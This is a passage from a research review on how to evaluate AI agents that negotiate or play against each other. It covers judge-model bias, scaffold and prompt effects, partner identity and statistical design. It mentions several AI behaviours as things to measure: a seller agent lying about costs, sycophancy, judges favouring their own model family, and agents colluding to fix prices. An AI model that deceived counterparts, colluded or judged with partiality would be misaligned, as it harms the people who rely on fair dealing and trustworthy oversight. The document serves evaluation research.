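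The panel's verdicts may still be wrong, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that experts have not yet audited them systematically. A wrong reference answer is hard to catch at the grading stage because the prompts describe it as already confirmed. If all three judges approved a wrong reference, an answerer who gave the right answer would probably lose the point, and the questioner would gain one for its own mistake. Because the judges are instructed to reject when in doubt, they will usually reject even a sound question if they can't check it, so the difficulty can't rise far beyond the judges' ability.

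Unanimity protects less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families short reasoning tasks that 100 people had also labelled. The models tended to fail on the same items. He estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with a standard formula:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. If LivingArena's three judges were equally correlated, they would be worth about 1.7 votes. This estimate is rough because Kohli's judges classified sentences, while LivingArena's checked questions.

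The bigger obstacle for pair testing is that a negotiation has no reference answer. A panel can check a sum, but it has to judge whether a concession was reasonable. Chen and colleagues also ran their ten models in Auto-Arena, where judges pick the winner of a whole debate, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of −0.018 with their other ranking. Even a careful panel's results are therefore specific to the contest and scoring rule.

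### Why judges may favour models like themselves

A judge may be partial without knowing whose work it is reading. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this by measuring how alike two models are in their answers and mistakes. Their measure, CAPA, starts from how often two models choose the same option in multiple-choice questions and removes the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

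CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is 0.147 / 0.347, or about 0.42. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also counts answers a model nearly chose. A value of zero means the models agree no more than two independent models would.

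Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark open-ended answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

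Some of that correlation reflects quality, because good models resemble good judges. After the study adjusted for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained significant for every judge. They don't establish a cause, and favouritism isn't needed to explain them. A judge that has learned a false fact will mark it as correct in another model's answer. If that is the cause, a reference answer would partly solve the problem, and it would be clear why a panel of judges can approve a wrong answer. The models date from about 2024, but the problem seems unlikely to fade, because the study also found that among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

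Two experiments from 2026 isolate the judge's effect by keeping the answer fixed and changing who grades it. Awuni and colleagues did this with four families of open models and found that all four judges gave their own family extra support, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Yi's answers, for example, got 49.7% of the available support from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1% from the others. Simply comparing how a judge treats its own family and others can confuse bias with answer quality. That comparison made Qwen's judge look heavily biased and Yi's almost neutral, but the other judges also favored Qwen's answers because they were better.

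Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested much newer models. Eight of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges didn't know which model had written each answer, and revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. The bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the models ranked whole conversations between a model doctor and a simulated patient, which is the closest of these tasks to a pair test. Doctors have not yet finished checking the answers, so nobody can say whether the models' rankings of their own answers were more or less accurate than the other judges' rankings.

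However, *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, checked whether judges were lenient with models from their own family and found no strong pattern. Its judges decided whether replies were acceptable, which may depend less on taste than ranking eight good answers does. A check for strong patterns could also miss a small bias. Because the two controlled experiments are so consistent, it seems safer to assume that a judge will favour models from its own family, much as Agent Island's voters favoured finalists from their own company.

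### A grading procedure

These results support a procedure that a team could write down before its first run.

1. Let a program compute everything it can, such as payoffs, deal rates and broken budget limits. Use judges only for what remains.

2. Hide identities. Remove model and company names from the transcripts, including places where an agent introduces itself, and vary which side the judge considers first. Ansari and colleagues' result suggests that this will remove little of the bias, but it costs almost nothing and guards against judges that do react to names.

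3. Exclude any judge from the same company as either side, and use the same panel for every pair. If each pair has a different panel, a gap between two pairs may come from the judges. Awuni and colleagues found that having a judge from one candidate's family on the panel changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Since models from different companies can also be alike, it helps to report each judge's CAPA with each contestant. Neutral judges can run out, though. When Chen and colleagues expanded their tournament to 18 models, all three of their former judges were among the players.

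4. Have at least two people grade a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should come from the transcripts under test and cover every model in every role. In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini passed a formal test for replacing a human reviewer when it graded answers written by people, and failed it on answers written by models. Sample size matters as well. With 60 items and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.

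5. Report agreement for each label, between the people and between the people and the judge. An overall figure can hide a lot. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, compared a judge with three experts on which of two evaluation programs was better. It matched the experts' overall choice in 39 of 40 cases but only 75% of their verdicts on single criteria, and 50% on the quality of the plan. The overall match was also fairly easy to achieve, as the experts preferred the same system in about 80% of comparisons.

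6. Publish the rubric, the exact prompts, the judges' versions and the rule for combining votes. Specific rubrics seem to help. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge a written list of subgoals for each task and reported kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 with a human rater. It counted ambiguous cases as agreement, however, which pushes those numbers up. A rubric won't remove bias by itself either. In Ansari and colleagues' study, judges favoured their own answers about as much with five written criteria as with none.

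The plan should also include the pass mark for the judge. The thresholds from the deception study, a kappa of at least 0.70 and at most 15% false accusations, are a reasonable starting point. Any label that doesn't meet them should be graded by human raters or left out of the results.

### When both sides contributed

Suppose Pair A's buyer had paid $1,200 for the laptop and warranty, even though it knew they were worth only $1,150 to it. The seller also lied about the cost. A single grade for the pair would show that the deal was bad but not whose fault it was.

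The simplest remedy is to write rules for each role and grade each side against its own. The seller must not state false costs, and the buyer must not exceed its valuation. If both break their rules, both violations are recorded, and one side's violation does not excuse the other's. In LivingArena, for example, an invalid question counts only against the questioner.

In free conversation such labels are less reliable. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) had AI judges and people label 40 rounds of negotiation, with some labels given to each side separately. When labeling whether a negotiator had volunteered information about its project, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people at a kappa of 0.66 for side B but only 0.21 for side A. The gap may be partly due to chance because there were so few rounds, but checking only the combined label would have hidden it.

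It also helps to find where a failure started. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorts the failures of groups of agents into four stages, and had four experts label transcripts without knowing which models were involved. The experts had instructions to judge each stage separately and not to treat a wrong final answer as proof of an error at the first stage, which is good protection against hindsight. Even so, their agreement on the first stage, which involves spotting values that an agent made up, was only 0.398. The automated judge agreed with their majority vote at 0.707, so the majority vote is a better reference here than any one expert.

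Labels record who broke a rule, but not whether the breach made a difference. To test that, an evaluator can rerun the scenario with one side replaced by a scripted partner that follows the rules. For example, the original pair might make bad deals 40% of the time, falling to 10% with a scripted seller, 20% with a scripted buyer and 5% with both. Replacing the seller lowers the rate by 30 points if the original buyer stays and by 15 if the buyer has already been replaced, an average of 22.5. The same calculation for the buyer gives 12.5, and the two averages add up to the full drop of 35 points. Game theorists call this way of dividing a joint result the Shapley value.

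The figures depend on the chosen scripts, so a protocol would have to fix those as well. The figures also measure influence rather than fault. A trusting buyer may account for much of the failure rate because a more suspicious one would have caught the lie, but few people would blame the buyer.

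## Fixing the prompts, scaffolds and budgets on both sides

Two teams can agree on how to grade the laptop sale and still get different results because they set up the agents differently. One team might let its seller look up the shop's records and reason at length before each offer, while the other gives its seller one line of instructions and a tight word limit. Both would report the result as GPT-5.2 selling to Gemini-3-Pro. A protocol therefore has to fix the set-up separately for each side, since a buyer and a seller need different instructions and often different tools.

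### What to write down for each side

The table lists the main settings, with an example of how each could spoil a comparison of laptop sales. The system prompt is the standing text a model receives before the conversation starts. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

| Setting | What to specify | How it could spoil the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and the service that runs it | The service switches to another version halfway through |
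| System prompt | Full text, including anything the scaffold adds | The scaffold adds "be helpful", and the seller gives discounts |
| Goal | What the agent should achieve and its price limit | One buyer must get a laptop, while another may walk away |
| Tools | Every tool and what it can reach | Only one side can look up the retail price |
| Memory | Which earlier messages the agent sees | The buyer loses the shop's earlier, lower offer |
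| Turn order | Who opens, and in what share of games | The same side always makes the first offer |
| Reasoning effort | The setting and the tokens actually used | One seller thinks ten times longer than another |
| Token and time limits | Limits per reply and per game, and what happens at the limit | A reply breaks off before the word "accept" |
| Safety filters | Which filters are on, and how a blocked message counts | A filter blocks an offer, and the log shows "no deal" |
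| Partner | The exact words about the other side | One buyer knows that it faces GPT-5.2, while another expects a human |

Evaluators can't make all of these equal. For example, companies name their effort settings differently. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a board game tournament and recorded the effort as "xhigh" for OpenAI's models, "max" for Qwen's and DeepSeek's, and "high" for GLM-5.2. The labels don't show whether these settings allow similar amounts of thinking. The best a protocol can do is require evaluators to report both the label and the number of tokens each agent used.

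It should also require teams to check their logs, because the settings they used may differ from the ones they intended. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) reports that he planned to allow scaffolded models 2,048 tokens per reply, but a configuration error held them to 1,024. He also found that 2,000 answers recorded as Gemini 3 Pro's had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and excluded them.

A protocol also needs a rule for unreadable replies. In Gringras's multiple-choice tests, one scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 14.7 points when he counted unreadable answers as unsafe and by 10.7 points when he left them out. A negotiation test would need to specify whether an unreadable offer counts as a failed deal, gets a second try or removes the game from the results.

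### Six models in four set-ups

Gringras's study is mainly about scaffolds and shows in detail how much they can change a score. He tested Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2 on questions from four safety benchmarks. Three are multiple-choice and cover social bias, common misconceptions and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes). The fourth checks whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that sound harmful.

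Each model answered the questions in four ways:

- In the direct set-up, it received the question and replied once.
- In ReAct, it reasoned in up to five steps and could use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt.
- In the multi-agent set-up, it wrote an answer, a second copy of the same model criticised it, and the first copy could revise it once.
- In map-reduce, it split the question into parts, answered each part separately, then combined the results into a final answer.

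Gringras registered his main hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, and collected 60,112 scored answers. Averaged over the benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. He had decided beforehand to treat any difference within two points as negligible, and both scaffolds fell within that margin. Map-reduce lowered the rate to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

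Much of that loss seems to have occurred because the models usually left out the answer options when they split a question into parts. Gringras logged 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of options in half of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 prompts for the separate parts. The copy that gave the final answer received the options, but it was combining work done without them.

To test this explanation, he put the options back for 200 questions on bias and misconceptions. Opus 4.6 recovered 91% of its loss, DeepSeek 66%, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 none. The missing options therefore probably explain much of the loss for most of the models, but not for all of them. These percentages are approximate, because the new prompts were also longer and included an instruction to consider the options.

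Question format affected scores even without any splitting. Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions with and without answer options. Without the options, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, and the scores for bias and misconceptions rose by about five points each. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score fell by 9.2 points. A program scored the multiple-choice answers while a judge model scored the open ones, so the difference in grading may explain some of the gap.

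Bargaining studies involve a similar choice between requiring a formal signal of acceptance and having a judge interpret free text. The two methods may give different deal rates.

### When averages hide opposite effects

Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but it changed individual models' scores a great deal. The table shows the percentage of answers that were not sycophantic. It leaves out Gemini 3 Pro because its sycophancy answers came from the wrong model.

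| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |

Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 differ by 38 points when compared directly, but by only 2.4 points under map-reduce. Gringras suggests one possible reason. When Opus 4.6 split a question into parts, it repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in about half of cases, compared with a quarter for Llama 4, and answers were more often sycophantic when this happened. However, he looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and it doesn't establish a cause.

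The critic's small average effect is also misleading. Some of the bias questions come with a passage that contains the answer, and others with a passage that leaves it open. Adding the critic lowered accuracy on the first kind from 84.9% to 67.9% and raised it on the second from 96.8% to 98.6%. A critic that looks for bias may make a model too reluctant to give an answer that the passage supports.

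The wording of the critic's instructions affects accuracy more than the critic's presence does. In a further experiment, Gringras sent 300 bias questions through a chain of four calls and varied only how forcefully the instructions warned about bias. The mildest version changed each model's accuracy by less than four points compared with a direct answer. The most forceful version lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral. A protocol in which one agent reviews another's work would therefore have to specify the reviewer's exact instructions, since a description such as "check for bias" is too vague.

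An earlier version of the paper identified refusals with a keyword program. Gringras later replaced it with a judge model and compared the two on five exploratory findings. The keyword program would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. For example, it showed a 14.2-point decline for DeepSeek where the judge model showed a 3.6-point rise. An evaluator who counts refusals in a negotiation would face the same risk, because an agent can turn down an offer in language that sounds like a safety refusal.

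Across the study, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. This gap mostly reflects how hard the benchmarks are and how far opposite scaffold effects cancel out across models. The choice of scaffold can still matter to a team that uses a single model, such as Opus 4.6, because the effect on that model may differ from the average.

These results all come from single models. Even the critic was a copy of the model it criticised, and no agent had a goal that conflicted with another's. Applying the results to pairs is therefore an inference, but it seems a reasonable one, because each side's scaffold changes what that side writes and so what its partner has to answer. The size of the effect could be quite different in pairs. A haggling agent, for example, has no answer options to lose, but it could lose its price limit or its record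 of earlier offers.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give more general reasons to expect differences. A questionnaire gives a model a short description and asks it to pick an option. An agent reads a messy stream of emails, files and messages, acts through tools, and interacts with its surroundings, while its scaffold structures its reasoning. They doubt that a bare model's answers carry over to the agent built on it, though they grant that this is still an open empirical question. Their argument implies that asking GPT-5.2 whether it would lie about the laptop's cost is a poor substitute for observing how it behaves when selling one.

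### The same player in two scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues come closer to pair testing, because their agents compete against each other. Their tournament used ten strategy board games, including Splendor and 7 Wonders, with three players per game and no conversation. Each player was a model running in a program such as OpenAI's Codex, Alibaba's Qwen Code or OpenCode, which works with models from many companies. These programs, which Zhang and colleagues call harnesses, serve as scaffolds by supplying tools and managing memory.

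For a fair comparison, one study replayed the same starting position with the same seat and the same kinds of opponents, changing only one player's scaffold or model. The score was the percentage of opponents that the player beat. At Splendor, Qwen3.8-Max scored 33.3% with the OpenCode scaffold and 91.7% with Qwen Code. It did better with Qwen Code in all six starting positions tested.

If the scaffold made no difference, the probability that all six positions would change in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.031. But Zhang and colleagues made four such comparisons, with two models in two games, and making more comparisons makes a chance result more likely. The standard correction multiplies the probability by four, giving 0.125, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Six positions were therefore too few to pass this test, however large the gain. Eight would have been enough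 if they had all changed in the same direction.

The other three comparisons showed gains of 8 to 17 points, all too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Zhang and colleagues reasonably call the Splendor result a reason to repeat the experiment. It would help if an independent team did this, because Zhang and some of the co-authors work at Alibaba, which makes both Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen Code.

A larger set of 72 matches suggests that a scaffold can change which of two models looks better. In OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat 58.3% of its opponents and Qwen3.8-Flash 33.3%. In Qwen Code, DeepSeek's score stayed the same while Qwen3.8-Flash's rose to 63.9%. The difference between the two models' gains was 30.6 points, but the 95% interval was −5.6 to 69.4, so the reversal may be due to chance.

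These were three-player games, and the results may not carry over to two-player games. Zhang and colleagues also ran two-player games, and the rankings at Splendor were almost unrelated to the three-player ones, with a correlation of 0.07. In another game, Brass, the correlation was 0.70. The opponents also differed, so the number of players may not be the only reason the rankings changed.

### Identical prompts or the best prompt for each model

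An evaluator must either give every model the same prompt and scaffold or find the best set-up for each one. In Zhang and colleagues' main tournament, three of the models played all ten games in both OpenCode and another scaffold, and their results show how much this choice can matter. Scores are percentages of opponents beaten, and costs are in dollars per player per game.

| Model | Score in OpenCode | Cost | Other scaffold | Score | Cost |
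|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.6 | 14.84 | Codex | 75.4 | 18.34 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58.3 | 14.98 | Qwen Code | 70.2 | 47.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 9.52 | DSH | 60.4 | 6.42 |

When every model runs in OpenCode, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Qwen3.8-Max by 17.3 points. If each model uses the better of its two scaffolds, the lead shrinks to 5.4 points. The first figure applies to someone who already runs OpenCode and wants to pick a model, and the second to someone who can also choose the scaffold.

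Using the same set-up for both models means that neither benefits from extra work on its prompt, but the set-up can still favour one of them. Gringras built his testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, and warns that small choices about prompts and about how to read answers may have suited it. His main result holds without Opus 4.6, with map-reduce lowering safety by 5.6 points instead of 7.3, but that check can't show whether the software favoured Opus 4.6 itself. The same words can also affect models very differently, as the forceful warnings about bias did.

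A shared prompt can even stop a scaffold from working. Gringras considered adding a fourth scaffold, which lets a model call itself on parts of a long text. When he used the benchmark's strict instructions as the scaffold's system prompt, GPT-5.2 stopped using the scaffold's special functions in all ten cases he tried. A low score in such a test would be weak evidence about either the model or the scaffold.

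Finding the best set-up for each model avoids these problems but creates others. The most obvious is unequal effort, since a team that tries 50 prompts for its own model and three for a rival will probably make its own model look better. Choosing the best set-up after seeing the results also overstates every model's performance, because some of the apparent improvement is luck. The 5.4-point lead above has this flaw. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing the set-up on one group of games and testing it on others, with equal budgets.

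The best set-up may also depend on the task and the budget. Qwen Code helped Qwen3.8-Max on average, but in the game Ark Nova the model scored 33 points lower with it than with OpenCode. Qwen Code also cost more than three times as much while using only 31% more tokens. Most of the extra cost must therefore come from the type of tokens, since reused input costs an eighth as much as new input, and output costs three times as much as new input. Because two agents with the same token limit can cost very different amounts to run, a protocol should specify whether it holds tokens or cost equal.

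Which prompt is best for an agent in a pair depends on the outcome being measured and on the agent it faces. The prompt that earns the shop the most money may also lead its agent to lie about what the laptop cost. A prompt tuned against a buyer who gives in easily may fail against a tough one. The evaluator therefore has to tune prompts for the main outcome the study named in advance, using practice partners that don't appear in the final test.

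Results also depend on whether one side or both get a tuned prompt. Suppose a seller and a buyer divide the $300 margin on the laptop. The table shows invented figures for the seller's average profit.

| | Buyer with the shared prompt | Buyer with its best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Seller with the shared prompt | $150 | $110 |
| Seller with its best prompt | $200 | $150 |

Tuning is worth $40 or more to either side, but the two effects cancel out, so a team that ran only the top-left and bottom-right combinations would get $150 both times and might conclude that prompts don't matter. Running all four combinations would show both effects, though every added setting multiplies the number of runs.

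For many purposes, one kind of result is enough. A shop with its own negotiating software needs only the results from tests with shared prompts, and someone testing two finished products should leave each as its maker supplies it.

A study needs results from both shared and tuned prompts when it makes a claim about the models themselves, such as that GPT-5.2 is a better seller than Qwen3-Max. The claim is much more convincing if the same model comes out ahead with both. If the order changes, the study should report that the answer depends on the set-up. Both results are also worth reporting when the test concerns a danger, such as two agents agreeing to fix prices. A model that behaves well under a shared prompt may behave badly under one written to bring out the dangerous behaviour, and readers need to know how much prompting that took.

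### Telling an agent who its partner is

An agent may act differently if it knows which model it is dealing with. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested this by falsely telling models that they were playing against themselves. In one experiment GPT-4o actually faced Claude Sonnet 4, and in another Llama 4 Maverick faced Qwen3.

The game had 20 rounds. In every round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so every point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player. The pair earns the most when both players contribute everything, but each player earns more by keeping its own points.

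Long and Teplica told players in half of the games only that their partner was another AI agent, and in the other half they gave the partner the player's own name. They also used three kinds of system prompt, which asked each player to put collective welfare first, asked it to maximise its own points or just gave the rules. They ran 100 games for each combination. They then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts, without restating the rules and the partner's name every round and without asking for the models' reasoning.

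The table shows how many more points per round, out of 10, a player contributed when it believed it was facing itself. Both players had the same type of instructions.

| Instructions to both | GPT-4o, first version | GPT-4o, reworded | Sonnet 4, first version | Sonnet 4, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective welfare | −2.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Rules only | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Own points | +3.0 | +0.1 | +3.3 | +0.5 |

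In the first version, the partner's name made GPT-4o contribute less when it was told to care about the group and more when it was told to care about itself. According to the paper's text, contributions fell under selfish instructions too, but its figures show a rise for all four models. A selfish player might contribute more if it expected a copy of itself to do the same, but the study didn't test that explanation.

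Most of the effect disappeared in the second version. Because Long and Teplica changed several things at once, they can't say which change was responsible. The constant repetition may have contributed. Sonnet 4's outputs sometimes mentioned it, and one included a complaint about a seventh reminder of the rules and its opponent. Two teams that each ran only one version would reach different conclusions about how much a partner's identity matters.

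The models are now old, but newer work also finds that identity matters. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol valued a counterpart's rewards only when the prompt described the counterpart as its own continuation or as a model with similar goals.

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents make joint decisions, such as electing a leader, with or without labels showing each agent's model family. With labels, the agents split into factions, and the success rate fell from 96% to 81%. When the experimenters shuffled the labels, the factions followed the false labels instead of the real models. A pair is too small to split into factions, so the drop in success may not carry over to pairs. Shuffling the labels is still a useful control, because it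 separates the effect of a name from the effect of the model behind it.

For pair tests, the safest default is to give both sides the same neutral description, such as "another AI agent", and to keep model names out of everything the agents can see, including message headers. A scaffold that puts "GPT-5.2:" before every offer reveals the seller's identity even if the prompt omits it. To study the effect of names, a team can add runs with true labels and runs with false ones. If a buyer bargains harder against anything labelled GPT-5.2, including other models, it is reacting to the name.

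## Choosing which pairs to run and analysing the results

Suppose a team has fixed its grading rules and set-ups and wants to test ten models at buying and selling laptops. Each model can sell to all ten, including itself, which makes 100 ordered pairs. With 20 scenarios, two possible scaffolds on each side (four combinations per pair) and ten repetitions, the team needs 100 × 20 × 4 × 10 = 80,000 runs. Testing each model alone in the same two scaffolds would take 10 × 20 × 2 × 10 = 4,000. An eleventh model would add 21 pairs and 16,800 runs to the pair test, but only 400 runs to the single tests.

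The price of 80,000 runs depends on the task. If a short game between two cheap models costs four cents, the plan costs $3,200. In Zhang and colleagues' board game tournament, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $15 per player per game. At that rate, with two players per run, the plan would cost $2.4 million. Most teams will have to leave out some runs, and which ones they can omit depends on what they want to learn.

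### Four baselines

A pair's score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Suppose one model drafts purchase contracts, another checks them, and 80% of the final contracts are free of errors. If the first model gets 85% right alone, the checker is making things worse. The comparison is fair only if the single model may use as much computation as the pair did. Negotiation takes two parties, but an evaluator can still ask one model single questions from a negotiation, such as whether a seller that paid $700 should accept $850. If the model gets those wrong, changing its partner won't fix the problem.

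Self-play takes up only ten of the 100 pairs. It shows what happens when the shop and the shopper use the same model, which will be common if a few models dominate the market.

A scripted partner might be a buyer that raises its offer by $20 each round until it reaches its budget. It will behave the same way next year, so if a seller's score against it changes, the seller or its set-up must have changed. But a seller can't charm or deceive such a buyer, so the score leaves out much of what makes a good negotiator. One script is rarely enough, because a seller that does well against a buyer that concedes easily may do badly against one that never raises its offer. Affonso used 13 scripts for the prisoner's dilemma alone.

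Swapping the roles helps show whether a model did better because of its ability or because of its role. When GPT-5.2 sold to Gemini-3-Pro in Liang and Xu's experiment, Gemini-3-Pro took 54.3% of the surplus, which might only mean that buyers had the advantage. With the roles reversed, Gemini-3-Pro took 57.0% as the seller. Since it took more than half the surplus in both roles, the role alone can't explain its lead.

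### Splitting a score into parts

With every pair tested, an evaluator can split each result into parts:

y_ij = m + a_i + b_j + g_ij + error

Here y_ij is the score when model i plays the first role and model j the second. The overall average is m. The term a_i is how much better or worse than average model i does in the first role, across all partners, and b_j is the equivalent for model j in the second role. The interaction effect, g_ij, is how much this pairing raises or lowers the score beyond what m, a_i and b_j predict. The error is the variation between repeated runs of the same pair.

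The invented scores below show the percentage of the largest possible joint gain that each pair reached.

| Seller | Buyer A | Buyer B | Buyer C | Seller's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 65 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 65 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Buyer's average | 65 | 60 | 55 | 60 |

The overall average is 60. B is an average seller, so its a is 0. C is a below-average buyer, with a b of −5. Without g, the formula predicts 60 + 0 − 5 = 55 when B sells to C. The pair scored 65, so g is +10.

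That difference could change which seller a shop chooses. A is the best seller on average, but a shop whose customers all use C would do better with B, which scores 65 with C, compared with 60 for A. Across the table, sellers account for 50% of the variation between cells, buyers for 12.5% and interaction for 37.5%. In Liang and Xu's nearly additive table, interaction and error together account for only about 1%.

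Two models are enough for a quick check for interaction. If there is none, the two mixed pairs should average the same as the two self-play pairs. B and C average 62.5 when they trade with each other and 47.5 when they trade with themselves, a gap of 15 points. Ramesh and colleagues reported that mixed Hanabi teams scored between the two self-play scores. This check is stricter, because without interaction a two-player mixed team should score halfway between them.

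### Why one run per cell is not enough

If each cell in the table comes from a single run, the +10 for B and C is g plus error, and the two can't be separated. The formula already uses nine free values to describe nine numbers: one overall average, two seller effects, two buyer effects and four interactions. The remaining effects follow because each set has to add up to zero. This leaves no data for estimating the error.

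Repeating the runs solves this. Suppose that repeated runs of the same pair have a standard deviation of 20 points. With one run per cell, the standard error of g in a three-by-three table is 13.3 points, so an estimate of +10 could easily be chance. With ten runs per cell, the standard error falls to 4.2, and the 95% interval for g is about 2 to 18. Even this would be weak evidence if the team had picked the most striking of the nine cells after seeing the results. The usual correction for nine comparisons widens the margin to almost 12 points either way, so the interval would include zero.

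### A method from psychology

Psychologists have dealt with the same problem since at least the 1980s, because how much one person likes another also depends on both of them. Their standard method is the social relations model. Schönbrodt, Back and Schmukle's *TripleR*, a guide to a software package for the model, splits A's liking for B into A's general tendency to like people, B's general tendency to be liked, and whatever is special about A's view of B. Psychologists call these the actor, partner and relationship effects, and they correspond to a, b and g. In studies of liking, the relationship effect accounts for about 30–40% of the variation, more than the actor or partner effect, which account for about 10–20% each.

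The model also helps combine studies of different sizes. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* gives an example in which six people rate one another. The variance of their estimated actor effects is 1.772. Analysing the same ratings in groups of five raises it to 1.894, and in groups of four to 2.112. With fewer partners, each person's average depends more on a few unusual relationships, which makes people look more different than they are. Kenny's correction gives 1.306 for all three group sizes. Without it, a team that tested four AI models would tend to report a wider spread in selling skill than a team that tested six, even if the models were equally varied.

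The method treats the participants as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much people vary in general. It therefore suits a question about current models as a group, such as how much the choice of partner matters, better than a question about GPT-5.2 in particular. Ten models from four companies are also a poor random sample, since several will share a maker and much of their training.

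People don't rate themselves in these studies, so the diagonal of the table is empty and the method works from the other cells. AI models do have a diagonal, and whether to include it can change the answer completely. Leaving the self-play scores out of the invented table gives these effects:

| Model | As seller, with self-play | As seller, without | As buyer, with self-play | As buyer, without |
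|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | 0 | +5 | −5 |
| B | 0 | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| C | −10 | −5 | −5 | 0 |

The new prediction for B selling to C is 60 + 5 + 0 = 65, which matches the pair's score, so the interaction effect has disappeared. The same is true of the other five mixed pairs. A is no longer the best seller, because its lead came from its score with itself, which is 30 points above the new prediction. A close fit is likely when five free numbers are fitted to only six scores, so a real study would need more models before concluding that the mixed pairs don't interact. But two teams could get opposite answers about B and C from identical data, so a protocol should specify how to treat self-play scores. The most informative choice is probably to estimate the effects from cross-play and report each model's self-play score as a departure from the resulting prediction.

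### Results that share a model

A grid that pairs each of ten models with every model, including itself, has 100 cells, and each model appears in 19 of them. If the service that runs GPT-5.2 switches to another version halfway through the test, all 19 of its results may shift together. Treating those results as independent makes a study look more precise than it is.

Kenny describes two further links. A model's effects in its two roles may be related, for example if a generous model both sells cheaply and pays too much. The two interaction effects within a pair may also be related. If B and C both list every term before they agree, they may do well whichever of them is selling. In that case, the two good results are not independent evidence that they work well together.

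This matters more for claims about AI models in general, which rest on a sample of ten, than for claims about the ten named models, which can draw on all 80,000 runs. If selling skill varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of ten sellers estimates the average for models in general to within about 7 points either way, however many times each one runs. Treating all the runs as independent could give a margin of less than 0.2 points. Resampling whole models instead of single runs avoids this mistake.

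### How many repetitions

The 95% margin of error for an average of r independent runs is about 1.96 × s / √r, where s is the standard deviation between runs. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a deal took place, s is at most 50 percentage points, which gives the following worst-case numbers of runs.

| Margin of error | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| ±20 points | 24 |
| ±10 points | 96 |
| ±5 points | 384 |
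| ±3 points | 1,067 |

Ten repetitions give a margin of 31 points, which is too wide to say much about a single cell. Running 20 scenarios with ten repetitions each narrows the margin for a pair's average deal rate on those scenarios to about 7 points. Estimating the difference between two pairs to within a given margin takes twice as many runs of each pair as the table shows.

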